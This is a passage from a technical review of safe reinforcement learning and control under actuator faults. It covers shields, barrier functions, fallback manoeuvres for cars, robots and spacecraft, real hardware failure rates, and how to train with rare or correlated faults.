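For the braking car, the monitor reports the fault too late to avoid a crash. A proof that assumes perfect brakes allows the car to coast until three steps are left. If the first brake command then fails, the car has two steps left but still needs three to stop.

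Some shields update their model instead. Könighofer and colleagues describe earlier work that re-estimates the probabilities during operation and periodically computes a new shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield continuously and reports a trade-off between safety and the exploration needed to collect data. Such a shield might have time to adapt to a slowly wearing brake, but it would not have time to adapt to a sudden failure.

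### Shielding with incomplete information

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, shield agents that can observe only part of their state. In one task, the agent crosses a grid with traps and can observe only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or somewhere else. With probability 0.1 it slips and moves two squares instead of one, like an actuator that executes a command twice. The shield tracks every square where the agent might be and allows a move only if it is safe from all of them. Building the shield requires knowing which slips are possible, but not how likely they are.

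In experiments by Carr and colleagues, agents without a shield broke the safety rule an average of 3,153 times during training and 1,023 times afterwards. Shielded agents never broke it, and after training they completed 95% of runs, compared with 40% without a shield. Carr and colleagues also split large grids into regions with separate shields, because a single shield took too long to compute. The shield's safety guarantee fails if the real system can make a transition that the model leaves out.

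The same method could cover a brake whose condition the controller can't observe. If the brake may have been dead from the start, "dead" remains a possible condition until the car slows in response to a braking command. Until then, the shield can allow only actions that are safe without the brake, which may rule out driving at all. A shield that used probabilities could be less strict. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that better inference about a hidden state permits less conservative filtering, so diagnosing the brake would let the shield intervene less.

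### Barrier functions for continuous commands

Shields of this kind choose from a short list of actions, whereas a motor can accept any torque within a range. For continuous commands, engineers often use a control barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive in safe states. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) describes a filter that changes the policy's command as little as necessary to satisfy a condition on h. In a simple form, the condition is:

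dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here α is a positive constant. The value of h can fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at the boundary, where h = 0.

For the cruise car, let x be the gap, v the closing speed and u the braking command, between 0 and 1 metre per second squared. A natural choice is h = x − v²/2, the gap minus the distance needed to bring the closing speed to zero at full braking. Then dh/dt = −v(1 − u), and with α = 1 per second the filter requires u ≥ 1 − h/v. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the filter starts to intervene when the gap falls below 40 metres and requires full braking at 32 metres.

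This leaves no margin for a weak brake at the boundary. If the brake delivers only 80% of its force, the car needs 40 metres to stop. To cover this fault, a designer has to use h = x − v²/1.6, and the filter then intervenes from 48 metres. If the brake delivers only half its force, a car starting at 50 metres is already outside the safe set.

*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) analyses how the safe set depends on actuator strength. Consider a system that drifts away from its target according to dx/dt = ηx + ζu, where ζ is the actuator's strength and u is between −1 and 1. The controller can hold this system within a distance r of the target only if r is at most ζ/η. One direction of an example in the paper has η = 1.4 and ζ = 0.6, so the limit is 0.43. If a fault halved ζ, the limit would fall to 0.21.

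*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) comes closer to a barrier designed for faults. It adds an unknown but bounded error to the applied command, and proves that a suitable filter keeps the system in the original safe set if the error is small. For larger errors, the system may leave that set but stays within a larger one. The designer still has to check that this larger set contains no collision. A fixed bound is also a poor fit for loss of effectiveness, because a half-strength brake causes a large error at full command and none when the car isn't braking.

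Actuator limits can make a safety filter fail even without a fault. A quadcopter has to tilt before its thrust can slow it down. Shi, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits*, simulated a barrier based on stopping distance that ignored this delay. It failed in 15% and 25% of episodes in two scenarios, while their own barrier, which accounts for the tilt, succeeded in every scenario they tested. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that when safety and actuator limits conflict, there may be no command that satisfies both. A fault tightens those limits, so a filter that always has a solution with healthy hardware may then have none.

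An active filter can also make the control loop more fragile. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) reports that one type of filter kept a simulated aircraft within its limits but left the loop with no gain margin while the filter was active. The gain margin is how much the strength of the response can change before the loop becomes unstable. Without that margin, even a small loss of actuator effectiveness could destabilise the aircraft.

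### The override uses the same actuators

A shield can correct a policy's bad decision, but it sends its command to the same actuators that the policy uses. If the brake is dead, replacing "coast" with "brake" has no effect.

Many filters evaluate a command by calculating what a backup controller could do next. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods. If the backup manoeuvre is full braking and the calculation assumes a healthy brake, a brake fault makes the filter too permissive and the backup too weak.

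Sensors raise a similar problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a filter using the same corrupted camera stream as the planner can fail when the planner does. The survey recommends that designers state the filter's control authority (how strongly it can influence the system) and its maximum delay. For actuator faults, the relevant authority is what the filter still has after the fault.

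A shield can compensate for some actuator faults by intervening earlier. Suppose a car needs three steps of working brakes to stop, and each brake command fails independently with probability 0.2. Forcing the car to brake with five steps left instead of three lowers the risk of a crash from 49% to 5.8%. If the brake has lost half its force, the car needs six steps to stop, so the shield has to intervene at least that early. Earlier intervention alone doesn't help if the only brake is dead.

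The other solution is an independent actuator, such as a separate brake that only the shield controls. This allows the shield to brake when the main brake is dead, but it still has to act early. The half-strength spare brake in the worst-case example needs six steps, so a shield that tries the main brake first and takes one step to detect the failure has to start with seven steps left.

The guarantee in *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026) leaves out this delay. The paper presents a controller that keeps a quadcopter on its path with three rotors after the fourth fails completely. The proof assumes reliable fault detection and an instant switch to three-rotor control.

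The second actuator must also fail independently of the first. Suppose each of two brakes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having failed. Both will have failed one time in a million if the failures are independent, but about one time in ten thousand if a tenth of each brake's failures come from a shared power supply. Even with two working brakes, the designer has to choose a safe fallback action, and stopping is not always safe.

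## When acting early or cautiously does not help

Braking early protected the car in the earlier examples because its brake commands failed independently, so the car could try again after a failure. Suppose instead that at each step the brake fails permanently with probability 0.01, whether or not the car is using it. The car is 20 steps from the obstacle and still needs three effective braking steps to stop.

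If the car starts braking with n steps left, the brake has to survive 20 − n steps of coasting and then three steps of braking. The probability of stopping in time is therefore 0.99^(23 − n). The last column of the table assumes the brake can fail only while in use.

| Steps left at the start | Brake can break at any time | Brake can break only in use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.826 | 0.970 |
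| 6 | 0.843 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

When failures were independent with a probability of 0.2, going from three steps to four raised the probability of stopping from 0.512 to 0.819. Here the same change adds less than 0.01, because a broken brake stays broken and the car can't use the extra step to try again. The extra step only reduces the time in which the brake can break before the car has finished braking.

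With the earlier penalties (1,000 for a crash and 50 for each step of early braking), braking one step earlier reduces the average crash penalty by at most 10 but adds 50, so the car should wait until three steps are left. This remains the best choice until the crash penalty reaches about 5,600. Above that, the car should brake at once, with 20 steps left, rather than at some point in between, because each extra step of early braking helps slightly more than the one before.

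If the brake can break only in use, braking early has no benefit and braking gently can do harm. At half force the car needs six braking steps, and the brake works throughout with probability 0.99⁶ = 0.941. The risk of a crash is therefore 5.9%, compared with 3.0% at full force. This assumes that a gentle application is as likely to break the brake as a full one. If it is half as likely to, the two stops are about equally safe.

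### Keeping an actuator in reserve

When use wears an actuator out, using it now lowers the chance of having it later. Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators*, include this in an MDP. They group the robot's commands by the actuator that carries them out, and add three things to the usual model:

- ρ(s, u) is the probability that the actuator survives command u in state s.
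- F(s′ | s, u) is the probability of moving to state s′ in the step in which the actuator breaks. The usual T(s′ | s, u) applies when it survives.
- I is the set of actuators that still work.

The full state is the pair (s, I). Suppose the robot gives command u, which uses actuator k. With probability ρ(s, u) the actuator survives, the robot moves according to T, and I stays the same. Otherwise the actuator breaks, the robot moves according to F, and I loses k permanently. The best achievable value is:

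V(s, I) = max over u of { R(s, u) + γ Σ [ρ(s, u) T(s′ | s, u) V(s′, I) + (1 − ρ(s, u)) F(s′ | s, u) V(s′, I − k)] }

The sum runs over all next states s′, and the maximum covers only commands whose actuator still works. I − k is the set I without k. The last term makes the robot plan ahead because it contains the value of what the robot could still do without actuator k.

The chance of a breakdown can depend on the place as well as the command, so wheels could break more easily on sand than on tarmac. Once one actuator has broken, the others do more of the work and are more likely to break, although one breakdown doesn't directly cause another.

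Ordinary discounting already models breakdown crudely. Baldes and colleagues note that a discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance at each step that the whole mission ends. But that chance is the same whatever the robot does, so discounting gives the robot no reason to spare its actuators.

The main example is a robot that has to travel from A to B on a six-by-six grid, using either wheels or tracks. Wheels are faster on roads but less reliable. Tracks also work off-road, but they are too slow for a highway bridge with a minimum speed. One route crosses this bridge, and the other goes through sand and grass.

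A planner that ignores breakdowns chooses the bridge route and plans to use the wheels all the way. In the paper's illustration, the wheels break just before the bridge. The robot can't cross on tracks, so it has to drive back to A and take the off-road route.

The planner that allows for breakdowns also chooses the bridge, but uses the wheels for the first four squares and the tracks for the next four. It then switches back to the wheels for the bridge and the road beyond, where the vehicle can finish the journey on its tracks if the wheels break.

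Using the wheels at the beginning makes sense because the detour after a breakdown near A is short. Suppose the wheels break with probability 0.02 per square and the tracks take one minute longer per square. Driving a square on wheels saves a minute but adds, on average, 0.02 times the length of the detour. The tracks are therefore better only once the detour would take more than 50 minutes.

Replanning after a breakdown doesn't solve this problem. A robot that replans with whatever still works, and assumes nothing else will break, also drives up to the bridge on its wheels. If the wheels break after it crosses onto an island, it may have no way back.

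The difficulty is computing time, because m actuators have 2^m possible sets I, each with its own table of values. Baldes and colleagues save work by solving the tables in order, starting with the smallest sets. A broken actuator never recovers, so each table depends only on itself and on tables with one actuator fewer, and the planner never has to return to a finished table.

Finished tables can also serve as starting estimates. The model assumes that losing an actuator never increases the expected reward. For each state, the highest value among the smaller sets of actuators is therefore a lower bound on the value for the larger set, and starting from it is usually much better than starting from nothing.

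The experiments measure work by counting how often each planner reads or writes a value. They vary the number of actuators on the grid from 2 to 12 by adding copies of the wheels and tracks. A general planner that treats all the pairs (s, I) as one large problem became impractical beyond 6 actuators. Solving the tables in order handled more, and re-using the estimates made 12 actuators take about as much work as 10 did without re-use. The work still grows exponentially with the number of actuators, and 12 actuators on this small grid give 147,456 combined states.

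These results measure computing time, not how often the robot reaches B. The model assumes that the breakdown probability of every command is known, that an actuator is either working or dead, and that the robot detects a breakdown when it happens. A learned controller could be trained in the same MDP, as long as its inputs include the list of working actuators.

For the wheels, the cautious choice is to leave them unused until the robot needs them. A planner can reach a similar conclusion without using probabilities. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020) gives an example in which a robot can walk or run along a corridor, and its designer has three models of what might go wrong. In the most pessimistic model, walking can cause minor damage, but running can break the robot permanently. The robot should walk even if a more optimistic model might be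 right, because breaking while running would also rule out every lesser goal.

### Testing an actuator early

An actuator that can break while idle may not work when the controller needs it, but a brief test can reveal the fault while the controller still has alternatives.

This example adds a spare brake to the car whose main brake breaks with probability 0.01 per step, whether or not it is used. The spare never fails but needs six steps to stop the car. The car can test the main brake by tapping it, which takes one step, doesn't slow the car, and shows for certain whether the brake works. The totals in the table include the penalty for early braking, but not any penalty for the test.

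| Plan | Chance of a crash | Total if a crash costs 1,000 | Total if a crash costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, brake with 3 steps left | 18.2% | 182 | 1,821 |
| Test with 20 steps left | 17.2% | 174 | 1,722 |
| Test with 7 steps left | 5.1% | 71 | 528 |
| No test, use the spare from 6 steps left | 0% | 150 | 150 |

The best time to test the brake is the last moment that still leaves the spare enough time to work. Testing with 20 steps left barely helps, because the brake has so much time to fail afterwards. Waiting until six steps are left would be too late, since the spare would then have only five.

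If the penalty for a crash is 1,000, testing with seven steps left is the best of these plans as long as the penalty for the test's wear and lost time is less than about 80. If the crash penalty is 10,000, the car should skip the test and use the spare from six steps left, because even a main brake that has just passed the test can break before the car stops.

Without the spare, the test has no value in this example because the car would do the same thing whatever the result. A real car might still be able to steer away or warn other drivers.

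If the brake can break only in use, testing it raises the total penalty from 30 to 31, before counting any penalty for the test itself. The brake is certain to work before the test, so a tap can reveal only damage that the tap caused. For the same reason, a robot in Baldes and colleagues' model never gains from a pure test. It always knows which actuators work, and each test could break one.

A test is least disruptive before the controller takes over. UN Regulation 157, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's help. Such a system may switch on only after it passes a self-check. The driver is still in control then, so a failed test causes little more than inconvenience. The rule also requires checks during operation, but its example is a check of the sensors' detection range, not of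 the brakes.

### When a strong command does harm

Testing an actuator can be dangerous if it might not stop afterwards. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second tests its brake for half a second at 6 metres per second squared. Normally the car slows by 3 metres per second, and the traffic behind can adjust. If the brake jams on, the car stops within 75 metres. A driver 30 metres behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds covers 45 metres before starting to brake. That is 15 metres more than the gap, so the driver hits the car even when braking equally hard.

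A gentler test is safer if the brake jams at the level of the last command. At 2 metres per second squared, the same driver would have time to respond and would come no closer than about 27 metres. But if the brake runs away to full output, the strength of the command makes no difference, and the controller needs a way to cut the actuator's power.

Small steps are also safer when commands are sticky. Suppose a drone has to move 1 metre to the right, with a wall 1.8 metres away, and each command executes twice with probability 0.2. A single 1-metre command sends the drone into the wall one time in five. If the drone instead moves half a metre and checks its position before moving again, it travels at most 1.5 metres. This can take two steps instead of one, so the drone has to start earlier. Acting early helps here only because it lets the drone use weaker commands.

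When an actuator is weak or drops commands, a policy should act early and strongly rather than cautiously, to make up for some of the lost effect. A policy trained only on those faults may therefore do worse than an ordinary one when an actuator sticks or runs away.

### Where a car can stop

A fallback action also has to lead to a safe state. A car in a car park can usually reach one by stopping. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits automated valet parking to 30 km/h. If the car detects damage to itself, it must go directly to its "minimal risk condition", which in practice means standing still. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in less than 9 metres.

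A car travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway needs 163 metres and nine seconds to stop when braking at 4 m/s², and it may then be standing in fast traffic. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, changing lanes if necessary and if the system can do so. Otherwise, it stops in its own lane. Systems that can't change lanes during this manoeuvre may operate only up to 60 km/h.

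A fault can prevent a car from reaching a better place to stop. Under the UNECE rule, the system may not change lanes if a failure prevents it from doing so safely. A car with a steering fault may therefore have to stop in its lane, even if the hard shoulder beside it is empty. A brake at half strength would double the stopping distance to 326 metres, but could also give the car time to reach a better place. The EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles call for a stop "in the safest possible place" and require the fallback manoeuvre to take account of the remaining braking and steering performance.

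Both sets of rules also discourage unnecessarily hard braking. The car should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared, though it may brake harder after a severe failure.

Regulation 157 also requires timely action. If the system can predict that it will soon be unable to continue, for example because a suitable stretch of road is ending, it must prompt the driver to take over, and do so early enough that the car could still stop if the driver didn't respond. The system normally waits at least ten seconds for a response. At a steady 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in that time and needs another 163 metres to stop, so the prompt must come at least 524 metres before the point where the system can no longer continue.

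A sudden brake fault gives no such warning, so the system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the fault. If the failure is severe, the system may start the fallback manoeuvre immediately.

Newer rules still leave manufacturers much of the choice of where a car stops. UN News (2026) describes global rules under which manufacturers must show that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new UN regulation as No. 185 and notes that its fallback requirements changed before the final version. Under a proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. The proposal's examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space.

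These outcomes differ greatly in risk, but they can all count as a completed fallback. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the vehicle engineers' standards body, says that systems with and without a human fallback must both aim for a safe location. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on reporting, notes that the draft regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place or require manufacturers to report a stop in one. A designer who trains a policy to reach a stop as the draft regulation defines it could therefore reward stopping in a live lane.

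ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. Whether to use one of these or a more complex manoeuvre depends on the situation, including what the car can still do.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

An aeroplane cannot pull over and stop as a car can, because its wings do not produce enough lift if it flies too slowly. The safe response to a fault is therefore usually to keep flying under control until it can land, as the pilot of Delta flight 1080 did. Height can serve as the safety margin. An aeroplane that glides 10 metres forward for every metre it descends can travel 10 kilometres from a height of 1,000 metres, but only 1 kilometre from 100 metres.

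A walking robot can stop safely in some positions but not in others. A four-legged robot with all its feet on the ground can often stand still, but a two-legged robot in the middle of a step will topple if it locks its joints. If its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the ground and starts 2 centimetres to one side of its foot, it will be about 20 centimetres to that side after 0.9 seconds. The robot's fallback action has to be another step or a controlled crouch.

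A robot in mid-step has to finish putting its foot down before it can stop, so an immediate "freeze" command is worse than a slightly later one. A policy that slows down before difficult ground may be safer, but only if the slower gait doesn't keep the robot balanced on one foot for longer.

### Approaching on a path that misses

A car heading for an obstacle will hit it if every command fails. A spacecraft approaching another can often follow a path that is passively safe, meaning it would miss the other craft if every command failed, and use its thrusters to complete the rendezvous.

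*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) applies it to a learned controller. Let p(t) be the approaching spacecraft's position relative to its target if it never fires its thrusters again, and let r₁ and r₂ be the radii of the two craft. The condition is:

min over t from t₀ to t₀ + T of |p(t)| − (r₁ + r₂) ≥ 0

The paper calculates p(t) with the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, which describe motion near a target in a circular orbit. For a spacecraft directly behind its target and moving towards it at speed v, they become:

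x(t) = (2v/η)(1 − cos ηt)

y(t) = y₀ + (v/η)(4 sin ηt − 3ηt)

Here x is the height above the target, y is the distance ahead of it, and η is the target's orbital rate in radians per second. If the spacecraft moves forwards faster than the target, it rises into a higher orbit instead of travelling in a straight line.

Suppose a spacecraft starts 100 metres behind a target that orbits every 95 minutes. If its thrusters fail while it approaches at 0.2 metres per second, it rises above the target's path and comes no closer to the target than about 45 metres. At 1 metre per second, it passes within about 11 metres. If the radii of the spacecraft and target add up to 15 metres, the slow approach is passively safe, but the fast one ends in a collision.

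Caution does help in this case, but because of the shape of the path, not because it gives a chance to repeat a failed command. The length of time checked also matters. The paper uses T = 500 seconds, less than a tenth of this orbit's period, and notes that only an infinite T guarantees safety for all time.

A thruster can also stop partway through a burn. The spacecraft may miss the target if the burn is completed or never starts, yet hit it if the thruster cuts out in between. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) therefore considers partial burns. In its example, the spacecraft must stay outside a 25-metre sphere around the target while it drifts for one orbit after a partial burn.

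Uncertainty about position and speed makes the calculation harder. *Chance-Constrained, Drift-Safe Guidance for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2024) describes an older practice in which engineers set the points along the approach by hand so that missed burns would be harmless. The paper's own method optimises the path for fuel or time while limiting the probability of violating the safety conditions.

A spacecraft can't always be passively safe close to its target, because it has to arrive there. According to *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025), an approach to the International Space Station has two phases. Farther away, the spacecraft must be passively safe, meaning that it will miss the station even if it loses all its thrusters. Close to the station, it must instead be actively safe, meaning that after a partial loss of thrust, the remaining thrusters can still prevent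 a collision.

*Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* favours active safety because a planner restricted to paths on which drifting is safe must reject many efficient ones. However, the escape manoeuvre depends on the thrusters that still work, so it fails if all thrust is lost.

The drift calculation is less reliable in some orbits. *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (2025) plans an approach at the far end of an elongated orbit around the Moon, and reports that its linear approximations can have significant errors near the orbit's closest point to the surface. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) includes an eight-hour approach near that closest point. If the spacecraft is no longer passively safe, the method can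 plan an abort burn to put it on a path that misses the target, but this also requires a working thruster.

This form of passive safety protects against missing thrust, but not against a thruster that is stuck open. A stuck-open thruster that accelerates the spacecraft at only 0.01 metres per second squared moves it 50 metres in 100 seconds, more than the 45-metre miss distance in the slow approach. To be safe from that fault, the spacecraft needs a separate valve to cut off the propellant, or enough distance to detect the push and counteract it.

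## How well the assumed faults match real ones

In Bacci and Parker's benchmark, each command sticks with probability 0.2, and the braking example uses the same probability for dropped commands. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real hardware fails. Nuclear power stations have some of the best records of hardware failures, because they count attempts as well as failures.

Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, counted how often the thousands of electric motor-operated valves in US plants failed to open or close between 1998 and 2022. Valves used at most 20 times a year failed 686 times in 958,420 attempts, or about once in 1,400. Valves used more often failed 177 times in 964,082 attempts, or about once in 5,400. The actuator contributed more to these failures than any other part.

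The benchmark's 0.2 is therefore about 280 times the failure rate of the rarely used valves and 1,100 times that of the others. It is high even for a whole system. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2023) calculate in *System Study* that a reactor cooling system with a turbine-driven pump and several valves fails to start 4.8% of the time.

Drone failures are much less well recorded. ElSaid, Adjekum and colleagues (2019) write in *A Test-Bed for Measuring UAS Servo Reliability* that commercial competition and cost limit what is known about servos, the small motors that move a drone's control surfaces. An air-taxi design study, *Battery-Electric Powertrain System Design for the HorizonUAM Multirotor Air Taxi Concept* (2023), takes its failure rates for motors and motor controllers from earlier literature. If these rates are per flight hour, the usual unit, each rotor loses its motor or controller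 about once every 7,000 hours. The study applies the same rate to different kinds of failure because data are lacking. According to *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations* (2023), most drone risk studies adopt a catastrophic failure rate between one per 100,000 and one per million flight hours.

| Actuator or system | Failure rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
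| Benchmark with sticky actions | 0.2 per command | Chosen by the researchers |
| Rarely used motor-operated valve | 0.0007 per attempt | Counted in service |
| Frequently used motor-operated valve | 0.0002 per attempt | Counted in service |
| Air-taxi motor | 9.2 in 100,000 hours | Earlier literature |
| Air-taxi motor controller | 4.8 in 100,000 hours | Earlier literature |
| Drone, catastrophic failure | 0.1 to 1 in 100,000 hours | Assumed in most risk studies |

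### What the records leave out of the usual models

Some real faults fit the usual formulas well. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) describes jammed servos that lock a control surface and faulty motor controllers that shut down a rotor. A constant loss of strength does not represent other faults, such as jitter, control resets, overheating or growing instability. ElSaid and colleagues cite NASA tests of more than 30 combinations of off-the-shelf drone components, including servos, in which over 60% of the combinations had problems like these.

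Ma's figures also suggest that actuators can break while idle as well as in use. The rarely used valves made about 6 attempts a year and the busier ones about 40. The rarely used valves therefore failed less often per year (0.0043 times compared with 0.0074), even though they failed about four times as often per attempt. If each valve has a fixed chance of failing per idle year and another per attempt, these figures give about 0.0038 per year and 0.00009 per attempt. Idle time would then account for almost nine-tenths of the failures of rarely used valves and about half of the others'. This estimate is rough because the two groups may also differ in design and maintenance, but it suggests that a model in which actuators break only when used would miss many faults.

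Failure rates also change over time. The rarely used valves failed about once in 900 attempts in 1998 and once in 5,200 in 2022, so a fault model that was accurate in 1998 would have overstated the failure rate almost six times by 2022. The failure rates of individual parts change with age too. ElSaid and colleagues cite a classification in which 68% of failures follow a pattern where new equipment fails often and the rate then settles. Only 11% follow a pattern with a constant rate, which most drone risk studies assume.

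Ma's count includes only outright failures, so it gives no rate for valves that have become slow or weak. Much of the research on robots involves training against this kind of partial fault, and the designer has to guess how common it is.

### Rare faults in training

A failure rate per hour has to become a probability per command before a designer can put it into an MDP. Take one fault in 100,000 hours, which *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025) gives as the design limit for "major" failures, those after which a drone can still land safely. A controller that sends 50 commands a second sends 18 billion commands in that time:

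1 / (100,000 × 3,600 × 50) ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹

An actuator that receives 50 commands a second and fails about once every 100,000 hours has a fault probability of about 5.6 in 100 billion per command. At a probability of 0.2 per command, the same actuator would average 36,000 faults an hour. The smaller probability usually describes the start of a lasting fault, so it belongs in the model as the chance that a working actuator breaks, not as the chance that a single command drops.

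At this fault rate, a policy would almost certainly never encounter a fault during training. A training run of 100 million commands, or 23 days of continuous operation, would contain 0.0056 faults on average, so only about one run in 180 would include any.

Making faults more common in training, without a correction, makes the policy too cautious. Suppose the braking car's commands fail with probability 0.001 in reality but 0.2 in training. The policy learns to start braking with five steps left, which adds a penalty of 100 to every stop. With the real brake, it should start with three steps left, where the average penalty is 3.

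The remedy is the weighting already described for whole episodes, which is called importance sampling. When faults affect separate commands, and m of the n commands in a run failed independently, the weight is:

w = (p_real / p_train)^m × ((1 − p_real) / (1 − p_train))^(n − m)

For the car that starts braking with three steps left, a run without failures gets a weight of (0.999/0.8)³ = 1.95. A run with one failure gets (0.001/0.2) × (0.999/0.8)² = 0.0078. In training, 48.8% of the runs crash and the average crash penalty is 488. After weighting, the average penalty falls to 3.0, the correct value at the real fault rate.

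This works for three commands but not for a thousand. In reality, 37% of thousand-command runs would have no failures, but training at a fault probability of 0.2 would practically never produce such a run, and weights can't correct for runs that never occur in training.

For lasting faults, the designer can instead insert one fault at a random moment in half of the episodes. If each episode is a one-hour flight and the real rate is one fault in 100,000 hours, flights without a fault get a weight of 2 and flights with one get 0.00002. A crash penalty of 1,000 then adds at most 0.01 to the average penalty per flight, so flying even slightly slower as a precaution would rarely be worthwhile.

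But such small weights also give the learner almost no training signal for recovering from a fault. Once the controller has identified a fault, the best response doesn't depend on how rare the fault was, so the designer can give recovery its full weight in training and apply the small weights only to decisions made before the fault. This separation doesn't work for a policy that can't detect whether the actuator is broken, because it has to use the same action in both cases.

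### Faults with a shared cause

An accurate fault probability can still give the wrong margin if the faults aren't independent. The braking car needs three effective steps to stop, and each command fails with probability 0.2. The table gives the probability of stopping in time under three assumptions. In the middle case, one cause disables the brake for the whole stop with probability 0.02, and independent faults account for the rest of the 0.2 failure probability.

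| Steps left at the start | All faults independent | A tenth from a shared cause | All from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.533 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.819 | 0.827 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 0.99998 | 0.980 | 0.8 |

If one cause makes all the commands fail together, the probability of stopping stays at 0.8 however early the car starts to brake. The car should wait until three steps are left, since braking earlier only adds to the penalty. Even a small share of faults with a shared cause matters when the designer wants a very low risk. With eleven steps left, the risk of a crash is about 1 in 53,000 if the faults are independent, but 1 in 50 if a tenth of them have a shared cause.

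Ma reports that about 12 of every 13 valve failures were not recovered, which suggests that repeating a command often wouldn't help. If a second command fails after 12 out of 13 first failures, the chance that both commands fail for a rarely used valve is about 0.00066, barely lower than the 0.00072 for one command. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.0000005. This is a loose estimate, because recovering a valve may involve more than repeating the command.

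Backup actuators can also fail together. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, measure this with the alpha factor:

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

Here m is the number of parallel components, and n_k is the number of failure events in which one cause disabled exactly k of them. For pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.0107, so about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps of a pair. Suppose each pump fails to start one time in a thousand. In a million attempts to start both, a shared cause would disable the pair about 21 times, and independent failures would disable it once.

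The alpha factor depends on the cause and the type of component. For pumps that fail to start because of their environment, such as heat, vibration or debris, it is 0.0347, about three times the overall figure. Ma and colleagues' starting estimates for valves, before they add data on the particular component and failure, are 20% to 100% higher than those for components in general. *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Stockton, 2003), a separate study published by the US nuclear regulator, covers shared failures in motor-operated valves from 1980 to 2000.

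These failures are becoming rarer. US plants recorded 164 common-cause events of all kinds from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020. Ma and colleagues warn that having fewer events makes the parameters harder to estimate. Designers of new robots have no comparable database.

### When the designer knows only a range

Even if faults have no shared causes, uncertainty about the fault probability leads to much greater uncertainty about the crash risk. If the car starts braking with five steps left, raising the fault probability from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the crash risk from 0.9% to 16.3%, a factor of about nineteen.

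Such a range is realistic. Twenty failures in a hundred tests of a brake give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.29 for its failure probability. For rarely used valves, Ma reports a distribution for use in US nuclear risk models with a mean of 0.00064 and 5% and 95% points of 0.00014 and 0.0014. If an accident required three independent valve failures, this tenfold range would make the accident's probability uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

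Using the average of the range can also understate the risk. If a brake's fault probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the risk of a crash with six steps left is 3.6%, about twice the 1.7% that the designer would calculate from the average of 0.2. The designer doesn't know which probability applies, so they can't treat the failures as independent. Each failure makes it more likely that the brake is the worse one and that the next command will fail too.

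To use the range in training, the designer can replace the fixed probability in the value equation with the worst one:

V(s) = max over a, min over p in [l, h], of (1 − p)·V_works + p·V_fails

V_works and V_fails are the values of the immediate reward plus what follows if command a works or fails. For the car, the limits l and h are 0.1 and 0.3. The expression is linear in p, so its minimum is always at l or h, and the learner compares only two numbers. For dropped braking commands, the worst value of p is always 0.3, and the car learns to start braking with six steps left. If the true probability is 0.1, its average penalty is 151, compared with 102 for the best starting point.

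For sticky commands, the worst end of the range for p can change from state to state. Executing a braking command twice may help on an open road but hurt on ice, so the minimum uses 0.1 on the open road and 0.3 on ice. This can make the policy too cautious, as with the jammed rudder that switches sides. The designer can instead draw one value of p at the start of each training episode and keep it fixed. This prepares the policy for average performance over the range rather than for the worst case. A policy with memory can also learn to brake earlier after its first failed command.

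A verifier can handle a range of fault probabilities with an interval MDP. For the car with five steps left, a range of 0.1 to 0.3 gives an upper bound of 0.163 on the risk of a crash, the same value the shield used. The bound holds for every fault probability in that range, but not for 0.35, nor when a single cause disables all the commands at once.

### Searching for damaging faults

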